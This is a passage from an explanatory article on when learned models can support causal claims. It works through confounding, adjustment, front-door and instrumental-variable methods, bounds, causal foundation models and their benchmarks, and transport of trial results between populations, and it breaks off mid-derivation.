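# When learned models support causal claims about the world

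## What separates a prediction from a causal claim

A prediction estimates something unknown from things already known. A causal claim is about what would happen if somebody intervened, for example by giving a drug or raising a price. A learned model is any system with parameters fitted to data, from a regression with three coefficients to a large language model. Most learned models are trained to predict, and people then use them for advice about what to do.

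European regions with more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so a model can predict birth rates from stork counts fairly well. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) ask what happens when a government uses that model to estimate how births would change if it doubled the number of storks. The model would produce an estimate, but the government shouldn't import storks on that basis, because the correlation does not show that storks affect births.

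The tools for separating predictive questions from causal ones are about a century old. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) traces them to the 1920s. In that decade the geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and the statistician Jerzy Neyman described experiments by the outcome each unit would show under each treatment. Donald Rubin later extended Neyman's scheme to data from outside experiments. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined the diagrams and the hypothetical outcomes in one framework, with the notation that most of the machine learning literature now uses.

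### Seeing and doing

P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome Y in the part of the population where X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y in the whole population if somebody set X to x in every case, whatever X would otherwise have been.

Observational data record what happened when nobody assigned the treatment for a study, and they yield P(Y | X = x) directly. Interventional data come from deliberately setting a variable, as in a randomised experiment, and they yield P(Y | do(X = x)). The two quantities are sometimes equal, but *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that they can differ by any amount, even when the intervention is tiny.

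### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with some disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. Its doctors give a treatment to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

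Of the 500 treated patients, 125 (25%) died, compared with 80 (16%) of the 500 untreated patients. Yet within each level of severity, the treated patients did better. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened here because doctors more often treated the patients who were most likely to die.

A model trained to predict death from treatment status alone can do no better than output 25% for a treated patient and 16% for an untreated one. These numbers are right as forecasts. If next year's patients resemble this year's and the doctors keep their habits, about a quarter of the treated will die, and an insurer who sets money aside on that basis will set aside the right amount.

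The forecast is a dangerous guide to treatment. If a hospital stopped treating patients because the model predicts a 25% risk of death with treatment and 16% without, deaths would rise from 205 to 250, since 40% of the 500 severe patients and 10% of the 500 mild ones would die. Treating everyone would reduce deaths to 175. The relevant comparison for choosing a policy is therefore 17.5% mortality if everyone is treated against 25% if no one is, which favours treatment. (This 25% matches the model's figure for treated patients only by coincidence.) The forecast would also become inaccurate if the hospital acted on it. The model assigns untreated patients a 16% risk, but if no one were treated, that group would include all the severe cases and 25% of it would die.

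Hernán and Robins (2020) give a similar example in *Causal Inference*, a standard epidemiology textbook. In their example, aspirin halves mortality, but people who take it die 1.5 times as often as those who don't, because physicians prescribe it to patients at high cardiovascular risk. They remark that a physician who mistakes this ratio for aspirin's effect and withholds the drug will face a malpractice suit.

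### The equations behind the table

A structural causal model makes the hospital's story explicit. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines it as a set of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of observed variables, and one function for each observed variable that determines its value from its causes. The hospital has three equations, in which f, g and h are unspecified functions:

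- Severity: Z = f(U_Z)
- Treatment: X = g(Z, U_X)
- Death: Y = h(Z, X, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything the modeller leaves unexplained, such as a patient's biology or which doctor was on duty. In this example they are independent of one another. In each equation, the right side produces the left, not the reverse. To represent do(X = 1), the modeller replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. This removes the doctors' habits from the model, while the disease and the drug work as before.

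The causal graph for these equations has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects: severity to treatment, severity to death, and treatment to death. The missing arrows matter more than the ones included, because an arrow only allows for a direct effect, of any size, while by omitting one the modeller assumes there is none. This graph has no arrow from treatment to severity, for instance, so the modeller is assuming that treatment does not directly affect severity.

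Severity is a confounder here because it affects both treatment and outcome, which creates an association between them beyond any effect of one on the other. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one, E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]. At this hospital it is 17.5% − 25%, or −7.5 percentage points, which is about one life saved for every 13 people treated.

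The causal effect has to be an average because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. An average can hide opposite effects on different patients. Hernán and Robins construct a population of 20 in which heart transplants have an average effect of zero, although the transplant kills six people who would have lived and saves six who would have died.

### Deriving the adjustment formula

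The misleading 25% among the treated is itself an average over severity:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

For the treated that gives 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.25. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of severe and mild cases among the treated, and they reflect whom the doctors picked. One can split the quantity of interest in the same way:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

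Both factors on the right contain a do, so neither comes straight from records. But the causal graph licenses two substitutions. Treatment does not change severity, so P(z | do(x)) is just P(z), the share of severe cases in the whole population. And among patients of equal severity, nothing that affects survival also influenced who got the treatment, so the treated are a fair sample of their group and P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z). What remains is the adjustment formula:

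P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

With the hospital's numbers, treating everyone gives 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.175, and treating no one gives 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The forecast and the effect therefore use the same death rates and differ only in the weights. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) expresses the difference as a single factor, P(x | z) / P(x), which for treated patients here is 1.6 in the severe group and 0.4 in the mild one. An equivalent method, which epidemiologists call inverse probability weighting, corrects for the doctors' selection patient by patient. Each treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mild patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, so the 125 deaths become 120 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 175 in a population of 1,000.

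Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, argues that causal inference is prediction for a target population whose outcomes are missing. The hospital example fits this description. The source is the 500 treated patients, most of them severe cases, and the target is all 1,000 patients had they been treated, half of them severe cases. The argument seems right, and it explains why ordinary machine learning is so useful for estimating P(y | x, z). But it doesn't explain how anyone knows that the death rates carry over from source to target, and Fernández-Loría agrees that answering this takes the special tools of causal inference.

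### What has to be true for the formula to work

The most important condition is that Z includes enough variables to leave no unmeasured confounding. Suppose the treatment does nothing, but doctors also withhold it from frail patients, and nobody records frailty. At each level of severity, a quarter of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients are frail. Among severe cases, 60% of frail patients and 20% of robust patients die. Among mild cases, the rates are 20% and 0%. These assumptions reproduce every number in the table, so the formula would still return a benefit of 7.5 points even though the treatment has no effect.

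The hospital also can't check its records for this problem. Hernán and Robins explain that to confirm treated and untreated patients are comparable, one would need to know how the untreated patients would have fared with treatment, which nobody observed. Randomisation gets around this because treatment then doesn't depend on how frail a patient is.

Adjusting for every recorded variable can introduce errors. The same table also fits a third story, in which a coin flip decided who got the drug and "severe" is a condition recorded a week later, which develops in 80% of the people who take the drug and 20% of those who don't. In that case the drug is harmful, and its true effect is the raw difference between 25% and 16%. Adjusting for severity gets the sign wrong because severity is a step on the way from treatment to death.

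Adjusting for variables from before the treatment can mislead too. Suppose wealth affects who gets treated, an unrelated inherited condition affects who dies, and either one prompts people to visit a clinic beforehand. Among clinic visitors, those without wealth are more likely to have the condition, so adjusting for visits creates an association between treatment and death that was not there before. For this reason, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, reject the old textbook definition of a confounder as anything associated with both treatment and outcome. They define it instead as a pre-treatment variable that belongs to some minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that removes confounding when adjusted for in full but not when any member is dropped. Applying their definition takes causal knowledge. If that knowledge is expressed as a graph, Pearl's back-door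 criterion can be used to choose what to adjust for. A set of variables meets the criterion if none is an effect of the treatment and together they block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

The formula also requires that both treatments be possible at every value of Z, a condition usually called positivity. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, there would be no data on the death rate for untreated severe patients. A flexible model would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from the mild cases. An analyst can at least check positivity by counting how many patients received each treatment at each value of Z.

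Finally, the treatment has to be well defined and affect only the person who receives it. Hernán and Robins imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms by exercising less and dies of a heart attack, but who in a parallel universe gains the same weight by eating more and lives. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" therefore has no single value for him. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* has the same problem, since "attendance" lumps together different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual. Spillover violates the second requirement. If the hospital's treatment ties up intensive-care beds, then treating 1,000 people instead of 500 changes the care each person gets, and the 17.5% figure no longer describes what would happen.

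### Correct answers and warranted ones

Saying that a model supports a causal claim can mean that its answer is correct, or that there is good reason to trust the answer before anyone acts on it. Either can be true without the other. A chatbot might correctly recommend the hospital's treatment only because its training text speaks well of most treatments, in which case it would have recommended a harmful one just as readily. An analyst who applies the adjustment formula gives the same advice on the grounds that the doctors chose by severity and by nothing else that affects survival. If frailty also influenced both the doctors' choices and survival, the analyst is wrong but may still have had decent grounds.

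Someone deciding whether to treat needs grounds for believing a causal claim, because they will learn whether it was correct only afterwards, if at all. Those grounds can come from a defensible account of how the data arose. They might also come from a track record, if the model's earlier answers to similar questions have agreed with experiments. It is harder to say how much a track record is worth when nobody can explain why the model succeeds.

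Checking whether a causal model is correct takes some interpretation. The natural test is to compare the model's predicted P(Y | do(X = x)) with the result of a randomised experiment. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that this test always presupposes a match between a real action and an operation in the model. If do(X = 1) means that patients take the drug, but the trial only prescribed it, the results might disagree because the model is wrong or because the trial's action doesn't correspond to do(X = 1).

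### Where the disagreements lie

Some researchers argue that justifying a causal claim always requires assumptions about how the data arose, which more data of the same kind cannot replace. Their central idea is identifiability, whether the data and the stated assumptions together fix a single answer, and the causal hierarchy theorem formally supports their view. They have also worked out when an effect found in one population holds in another. A rival approach is to look for relationships that stay the same across hospitals, regions or years, on the assumption that accidental associations vary from place to place and causal ones mostly don't. Other researchers think that sufficiently capable models have already learned causal structure during training, whether or not anyone wrote down a graph. Others point out that people like the insurer never needed P(Y | do(X = x)), and suspect that the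 same is true of many decisions.

Much of this can be tested empirically. Researchers can compare effects estimated from observational data with those measured in randomised experiments on the same treatment. They can test whether a language model that answers a causal question correctly derived the answer or reproduced it from its training data, and whether a model can forecast experimental results that were not in its training data. Evidence is also accumulating on what happens when people act on a deployed system's output as though it were causal advice.

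## The view that causal claims need assumptions the data cannot supply

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized this view as "no causes in, no causes out". Anyone who draws a causal conclusion from observational data has already made a causal assumption, knowingly or not. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and their colleagues have proved theorems that formalize this view. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) quotes Pearl's conclusion that deep-learning systems with only observational data and no causal model "will never be able to answer questions about interventions".

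### Three layers of questions

Pearl sorts questions into three layers. The first two, association and intervention, correspond to seeing and doing in the hospital example. The third layer, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case under conditions that did not occur, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

An analyst can use a structural causal model to answer questions in all three layers. For a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the background values that fit what happened to this patient and reruns the equations with the other treatment.

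Each layer contains information that the one below lacks. If half the patients die in each arm of a perfect randomised trial, the drug may do nothing or, in an extreme version of the heart-transplant example, it may save everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have survived. These cases differ in the correlation between a patient's outcomes with and without the drug, which is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no real dataset reveals this correlation, even with randomisation.

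### Two lamps and a coin

Association and intervention can differ even with just two variables. Let U be the outcome of an unobserved fair coin flip, either 0 or 1.

- In model A, X = U and Y = U.
- In model B, X = U and Y = X.

Suppose X and Y are lamps. In A, a hidden switch controls both. In B, the switch controls only X, and a light sensor turns Y on whenever X is lit. Either way, the records show both lamps on half the time and both off the other half.

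Now somebody turns the first lamp on by hand. In model A, the second lamp still follows the hidden switch, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2. In model B, the sensor always turns the second lamp on in response, so the probability is 1. The average treatment effect is therefore 0 in A and 1 in B, even though the two models produce identical observational data.

Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem (2020) generalises the example. A true model's second layer collapses to its first if every structural causal model that shares its observational distribution also shares its interventional distributions. By the theorem, the set of true models for which this happens has measure zero, meaning that a model picked at random from a continuous distribution over all models would have zero probability of being in the set. The same holds for a collapse of the third layer to either of the others.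 The usual paraphrase is that, for almost all models, the data of one layer do not determine the layers above.

The theorem says "almost" because the layers can collapse in some cases. If everyone who takes a poison dies and everyone who doesn't take it lives, a trial also settles what would have happened to each person, so the third layer collapses to the second. When a layer doesn't collapse, some question in it stays open, but not necessarily every question. The "almost" also refers to a measure over conceivable models, which doesn't tell us how often each kind occurs in nature. The theorem's main restriction is that it covers only what follows from data without causal assumptions. It therefore doesn't conflict with the adjustment formula, which relies on a graph that somebody supplied. It also doesn't rule out learning about causes from data that include experiments.

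### Why more data or a larger network does not help

Any training procedure that receives records from the lamps will give the same answer whether A or B produced them. An estimate of 3/4 for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is off by 1/4 in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more than 1/4 in one of them.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general version for models with yes/no variables. They measure a learner's error as the share of interventions whose result it gets wrong. The learner's worst-case expected error, over all the models that fit the data perfectly, is at least half the largest disagreement between any two of them. This lower bound does not shrink as the sample grows if the models disagree about combinations of values that never arise without intervention, such as the first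 lamp being on while the switch is off.

They also showed the problem in image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which the ink's colour tracked the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when single digits were edited, the networks' outputs differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases, as often as colour-based labels would have. Testing on held-out images could not have revealed this, because shape and colour always agreed in those images too.

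Even a neural network expressive enough to represent the true mechanism may not recover it from observational data. Xia and colleagues studied neural causal models, which are structural causal models in which every equation is a neural network and the background variables are uniform random numbers. They proved that for any structural causal model over variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it exactly in all three layers. They also proved that the hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks, so matching the observational data almost never determines the interventional answers. Expressiveness contributes to the problem, because a network that can represent both lamp circuits fits the records equally well as either one. The initial weights or the optimiser, rather than evidence, then determine which model training produces.

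More data can also increase confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer but the records contain only by-products of smoking, such as yellowed fingers and purchases of lighters. In *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, Ramos (2026) considers a researcher who tests such proxies one by one and reads each significant association as a cause. Ramos proves that as the sample grows, the probability of concluding that yellow fingers cause cancer approaches 1, because the associations are real and any consistent test will eventually find them. The false finding will replicate for the same reason, so the usual safeguards against chance results won't catch it.

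### What assumptions make possible

A causal quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if all models that satisfy the assumptions and have the same observational distribution agree on its value. Assumptions help by ruling out models. In the lamp example, assuming that X comes before Y and that they have no common cause rules out model A, so the effect must be 1.

Once the assumptions are written as a causal graph, a mechanical procedure can check whether an effect is identifiable. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules, which specify when a graph permits dropping an observation from an expression, exchanging an action for an observation, and dropping an action. The derivation of the adjustment formula used the last two. In 2006, Shpitser and Pearl, and separately Huang and Valtorta, proved the rules complete. Given any graph, a complete procedure either returns a formula for the effect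 in terms of observational data or establishes that no such formula exists, because two models fit both the graph and the data but disagree about the effect. The procedure doesn't determine whether the graph is true or guarantee that a dataset of realistic size will yield a usable estimate.

Xia and colleagues built the same test out of neural networks. They restrict the networks to a given graph and fit two of them to the data, pushing one towards the highest possible value of the effect and the other towards the lowest. If both still give the same value, the effect is identifiable and that value is the estimate.

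**The front-door method.** An effect can be identifiable even when nobody recorded the confounder. Suppose frailty influences both who gets a drug and who dies, and is missing from the records. Suppose also that the drug acts only by bringing blood pressure under control, and that frailty has no influence on blood pressure except through the choice of treatment. Half the patients take the drug. Blood pressure comes under control in 80% of them and in 20% of the rest. The death rates are:

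| | Pressure controlled | Pressure not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20% | 40% |
| Untreated | 10% | 30% |

Overall, 24% of treated patients and 26% of untreated patients die, so the drug looks almost useless. The front-door method estimates the two links in the chain separately. Frailty doesn't distort the link from drug to blood pressure, so the 80% and 20% are causal. It does distort the link from blood pressure to death, but only by way of who took the drug, so adjusting for the drug is enough. Averaging each column with equal weights gives 15% mortality with controlled pressure and 35% without. Chaining the links gives 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 35% = 19% mortality if everyone takes the drug, and 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 35% = 31% if nobody does. The drug's benefit is 12 points. In general, with M for the intermediate variable:

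P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Stith and colleagues note that analysts use this method much less than ordinary adjustment. It requires a recorded variable that carries the drug's entire effect and that the confounder does not directly affect, and such a variable is rarely available.

**Instrumental variables.** An instrument is something that changes who gets treated and has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose a hospital mails invitations to patients chosen at random. Of those invited, 60% take the drug and 22% die. Of the others, 20% take it and 26% die. The invitations led another 40% of patients to take the drug and thereby reduced mortality by 4 percentage points, so the drug reduced mortality among those patients by 4/0.4 = 10 points.

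*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ratio generally applies only to people whose treatment the instrument changed. It also requires that the invitation causes nobody to refuse the drug. Extending the result to all patients requires a further assumption, for example that the drug works equally well for people whose treatment the invitation didn't change.

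**Bounds.** Assumptions too weak to give a single answer may still narrow the range of possible answers. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, 125 of the 500 treated and 80 of the 500 untreated died. Suppose we assume nothing about how doctors chose whom to treat. Had everyone been treated, the 125 deaths would still have occurred, along with anywhere from 0 to 500 deaths among the others, so mortality would have been between 12.5% and 62.5%. By the same reasoning, mortality with no treatment would have been between 8% and 58%. The average effect of treatment on mortality therefore lies between −45.5 and +54.5 percentage points. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. For a yes/no treatment and outcome, they always span 100 points, half the conceivable range, and always include zero, so without further assumptions the records can't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

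Sensitivity analysis narrows these very wide bounds by assuming a limit on hidden confounding. The analyst picks a level, Γ, that limits how much the hidden confounder may differ between patients who got a treatment and all patients with the same recorded features, then finds the smallest and largest effects compatible with the data and that limit. At the lowest Γ there is no hidden confounding, and the bounds meet at a single number. The bounds widen as Γ rises, and the analyst can see at what level they first include zero.

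### Networks trained on simulated causes

Causal foundation models might seem to be a way around all this. The user supplies a table of treatments, outcomes and other variables, and a pretrained network returns an estimated effect in seconds, with no graph and no formula. Stith and colleagues describe how developers train one:

1. Draw a structural causal model at random from a distribution that the developers wrote, called the prior.
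2. Run its equations to generate an observational dataset.
3. Replace the treatment equation with a fixed value and run the model again, which gives the true result of the intervention.
4. Show the network only the observational dataset and a query, such as one patient's features and a treatment. Score it by the probability it gave to the true result, and adjust its weights.

Developers repeat this for huge numbers of simulated models. They have to simulate because no real dataset contains the right answer for each patient under each treatment. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network takes a real dataset as input the way a chatbot takes a prompt.

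If half the simulated lamp circuits were of type A and half of type B, such a network would receive identical records from both, and its best prediction of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) would be 3/4. A million more records would not change that. If the simulator produced only type B, the network would learn to predict 1, and it would also predict 1 for records from type A. The causal assumptions enter through the simulator, so Cartwright's slogan applies to these models too.

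The first three models differ mainly in what their priors rule out.

| Model | Simulated models in training | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Random graphs, some with hidden confounders | The real process resembles the simulated ones |
| CausalPFN | Treatment depends only on recorded variables | No hidden confounding |
| CausalFM | Separate sets for adjustment, front-door and instruments | The user has picked the right set |

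CausalPFN, by Balazadeh and colleagues, draws its simulated outcomes from columns of real and synthetic tables. According to Danisman and colleagues, it then assigns treatment with a probability that depends only on the recorded variables, so no training example contains a hidden confounder. Balazadeh and colleagues proved that its estimates converge to the true effect as the dataset grows if and only if that effect is identifiable given the models in the prior.

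Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, introduced CausalFM, which has separate networks for different settings and relies on the user to decide which setting applies. They also proved that if a prior gives weight to models that fit the data but violate the identifying assumptions, its estimates generally won't converge to the truth unless the violations cancel out on average. The answer of 3/4 for the lamps is an example.

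Do-PFN has such a broad prior. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, prove that training brings the network's predictions as close as possible to the true interventional distributions, on average over the simulator, but they note that this doesn't make every effect estimable. They want the network to give a suitably wide spread of predictions when an effect is not identifiable, and it did so in simulations with an unobserved confounder. Its errors in those simulations were also smaller than those of the comparison methods, which they attribute to subtle traces that a causal process can leave in observational data. This explanation is plausible inside the simulator, where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, because such restrictions can leave detectable asymmetries. It is a further assumption that hospital records contain the same traces.

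Dont-PFN, a second network trained on the same prior to predict ordinary observational outcomes, did significantly worse than Do-PFN at predicting the results of interventions. This comparison isolates what the simulated interventions contribute.

### What the benchmarks show

Stith and colleagues compared the three models on data derived from a well-known American job-training study. The outcomes were simulated using only recorded variables, so the true effects were known and there was no hidden confounding. The table gives the error in the average treatment effect as a fraction of the true effect, for two comparison groups.

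| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank their estimates of the effect almost to zero. CausalPFN came close to inverse probability weighting, a much older method. When estimating effects for individuals, it roughly matched the best conventional estimator and took 18 seconds instead of 30 minutes. Its prior also matched the benchmark exactly, since both exclude hidden confounding.

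Ma and colleagues had tested the same three models on data from the same job-training study, but simulated the outcomes themselves. CausalFM had the lowest average error in individual effects, Do-PFN was just behind and CausalPFN came last, although the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. When the ranking depends on who wrote the simulation, it is little help in choosing a model for real data.

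Jung and colleagues built a benchmark of 40 simulated worlds, each with a confounder, an intermediate variable, an instrument and two noisy measurements of the confounder. The people and the true effects were the same in all four versions of the benchmark. The versions differed only in which of these extra variables the methods could use, and therefore in how the effect could be identified. CausalFM, a causal foundation model, had the lowest error with the instrument. In the other three versions, the lowest error came from combining an explicit identification formula with TabPFN, a network pretrained only to predict missing entries in tables.

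This result favours the assumptions-first view, because the combination uses a formula that people wrote for the causal step and uses the network only for prediction. The formula still has to suit the data. On one version of the job-training data, TabPFN's mean squared error was 15 with one standard formula and 145 with another, while CausalPFN's was 11.

Jung and colleagues also altered their worlds to see how the estimates would change. When they reversed the direction of the confounding but kept the true effect the same, CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not change to match. They also ran a test on three real randomised trials, using outcomes measured before treatment began, for which the true effect must be zero. CausalFM did well on all three, but this is weak evidence that it works, because a model that shrinks effects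 towards zero has an advantage when the right answer is zero.

### When the data violate the prior

Most of these benchmarks satisfy the assumptions in at least one of the priors, but real data may not. Suppose CausalPFN is given the hospital's records in the case where the treatment does nothing and doctors withhold it from frail patients. In every model in its prior, the treatment causes the remaining difference between treated and untreated patients. With enough records, CausalPFN's estimate should therefore settle near the false benefit of 7.5 points that the adjustment formula gives, and its uncertainty should shrink.

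Experiments broadly agree with this. When Jung and colleagues hid a confounder, most models' error rose sharply. Robertson and colleagues found that all methods got worse in simulations with hidden confounding, though Do-PFN remained the best. Data can also depart from a prior in other ways. Stith and colleagues report that Melnychuk and colleagues found bias in some existing models' estimates of average effects and tentatively traced it to priors with too little confounding of any kind. Ham and colleagues studied the errors that arise when users include variables recorded after treatment.

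One response is to train networks to output bounds. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (Javurek, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) does this for sensitivity analysis, though the user still has to choose Γ. The simulator doesn't supply the bounds, so the researchers had to compute them. For each simulated patient and treatment, they searched for the hidden-confounder distribution that pushed the outcome as far as possible in one direction, with a penalty for stronger confounding. They varied the penalty to get bounds at every level of Γ. They trained the network on 10,000 simulated datasets. On new datasets from the same simulator, its 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5% of the time.

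They could have trained a network to output a probability distribution for the effect itself and taken the bounds from its extremes. Balazadeh and colleagues do this in a 2026 model for instrumental variables, and Stith and colleagues report that its bounds are more reliable than those of conventional methods. Javurek and colleagues object to the approach in principle because, although data can narrow an unidentified effect down to an interval, the spread of probability within that interval depends entirely on the prior. The lamp example supports this objection. If 99% of the simulated circuits behind a set of records were of type B, a 95% interval would exclude A's answer, and no amount of further data would change that.

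Estimating counterfactual quantities also requires assumptions that the data cannot supply, even when the data come from a trial. Danisman and colleagues train networks on both outcomes of each simulated patient, so that the networks learn how the two outcomes are correlated. This improved accuracy in most of their tests. It also gives a more plausible account of how effects vary between patients than assuming that the two outcomes are independent, as most earlier models do by default. But no real dataset reveals that correlation, so a user's estimate of it depends heavily on the simulator.

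### Do untestable assumptions only move the problem?

A sceptic can object that the hospital has gained nothing. It didn't know whether the treatment worked, and now it has to know that doctors chose treatments based on severity and nothing else that affects survival. Its records can't confirm that either. Ramos, who supports observational research, concedes much of this. Analysing the data doesn't make the causal assumptions any more or less reasonable. It estimates how large the effect is if they hold.

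The uncertainty remains, but other people can now help to reduce it. Nobody at the hospital knows from experience whether the treatment lowers mortality by 7.5 points, but several people there will know whether doctors hold it back from frail patients. Drawing a graph also takes less knowledge than giving the answer, since the size of each effect is left to the data. Some of the graph's claims can be refuted with the records, such as an implication that two variables are independent among patients of equal severity.

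An explicit assumption also lets critics ask how wrong it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the hospital example, frailty could explain the whole apparent benefit only if it were twice as common among untreated patients as among treated ones and tripled the death rate in severe cases. A doctor can judge whether an unrecorded trait that strong is likely. If the dispute matters enough, the hospital can run a trial, in which random assignment makes the assumption true.

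Experiments also depend on assumptions. Khanzadeh and colleagues developed a procedure that starts from a set of candidate models, runs an intervention for which their predictions differ, discards those that predicted the wrong result, and repeats until no permitted intervention can separate the rest. On the coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The surviving candidates are guaranteed to be right about every permitted intervention, provided that the original candidates included the true model. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning, although 20 extra random interventions exposed 69% of such failures.

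Readers can dispute assumptions only if researchers state them, and Ramos cites a systematic review which found that researchers often leave the assumptions behind their graphs implicit or under-reported. Causal foundation models could make this worse. A doctor can contest an arrow from frailty to treatment, but would struggle to contest a prior that is a probability distribution over randomly generated neural networks. According to Stith and colleagues, nobody has yet published research on how good these priors are. CausalFM makes the most important choice explicit, since the user must decide whether the data suit adjustment, the front-door method or an instrument before the network runs. Ma and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis for users who doubt that choice.

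## Carrying causal effects from one population to another

Even a perfect randomised trial measures an effect only in its participants. Applying the result in another city assumes that the people there resemble the participants in whatever matters for the effect. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* points out that trial participants are in practice a convenience sample, because they are whichever eligible patients came to the clinic during recruitment.

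Researchers usually discuss this problem as "external validity", and mostly list what might go wrong. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) instead set out what would have to be true for an effect to carry over. They think few people had tried this because citing a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption attracts criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They call an effect transportable if an analyst can compute it for a new population by combining findings from another population with observational data on the new one.

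### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal graph with added marks showing which mechanisms may differ between two populations. The analyst starts from a graph that holds in both, then draws an arrow from a marker, S, into every variable whose mechanism might differ. In a structural causal model, a variable's mechanism differs if its equation or the distribution of its unexplained influences differs.

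As in an ordinary causal graph, the missing arrows represent assumptions. An analyst who draws no arrow from S to the outcome is assuming that the same causes produce the same outcomes in both populations. An analyst who knew nothing about the new population would have to draw an arrow from S to every variable, and the trial would then be no help.

Let P be the observational distribution in the study population, I the results of experiments there, and P_new the observational distribution in the new population. The effect P_new(y | do(x)) is transportable if P, I and P_new together determine its value in every pair of models that fits the selection diagram. Transportability extends identifiability by also using experiments from another population.

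Pearl and Bareinboim work through three cases of applying a trial result from Los Angeles to New York. In all three, a recorded variable Z is distributed differently in New York, but each case needs a different formula.

### An older population

Suppose Z is age, and the cities differ only in their age distributions. The marker S has an arrow into age and no others. The effect in New York splits by age in the usual way:

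P_new(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_new(y | do(x), z) P_new(z | do(x))

Treatment doesn't change anybody's age, so the last factor is just P_new(z), which New York's records supply. And because the cities differ in nothing but age, people of the same age respond alike in both, so the first factor equals the P(y | do(x), z) that the trial measured. The result is the transport formula:

P_new(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P_new(z)

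Suppose the treatment raises a health score by 2 points in the young and by 10 in the old. In Los Angeles, where 70% are young, the average effect is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. In New York, where 40% are young, it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8. An analyst with individual records from the Los Angeles trial can also get the New York average by counting each young participant 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 times and each old one 0.6/0.3 = 2 times.

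Demographers have reweighted like this for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add that it is legitimate only if the reweighting variables precede treatment and block every path in the diagram from S to the outcome once an experimenter sets the treatment.

### A proxy for age

Now suppose nobody recorded age, and Z is a score on a language test. Older people score higher, but language skill has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. The two cities have the same age distribution, and they differ only in that New Yorkers acquire the skill younger. Out of every 100 people:

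| | Low skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 60 young | 10 young, 30 old |
| New York | 40 young | 30 young, 30 old |

With effects of 2 and 10 as before, the effect in the Los Angeles trial would be 2 in the low-skill group and 8 in the high-skill group, which averages to 4.4. An analyst who noticed New York's higher test scores and reweighted by skill would get 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6, but the effect in New York is still 4.4 because the mix of ages is the same. The analyst wrongly assumes that highly skilled New Yorkers respond like highly skilled Angelenos, when they are younger on average and the effect on them is only 6.

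To derive the right formula, split the effect by age, even though age is missing from the data:

P_new(y | do(x)) = Σ_age P(y | do(x), age) P(age) = P(y | do(x))

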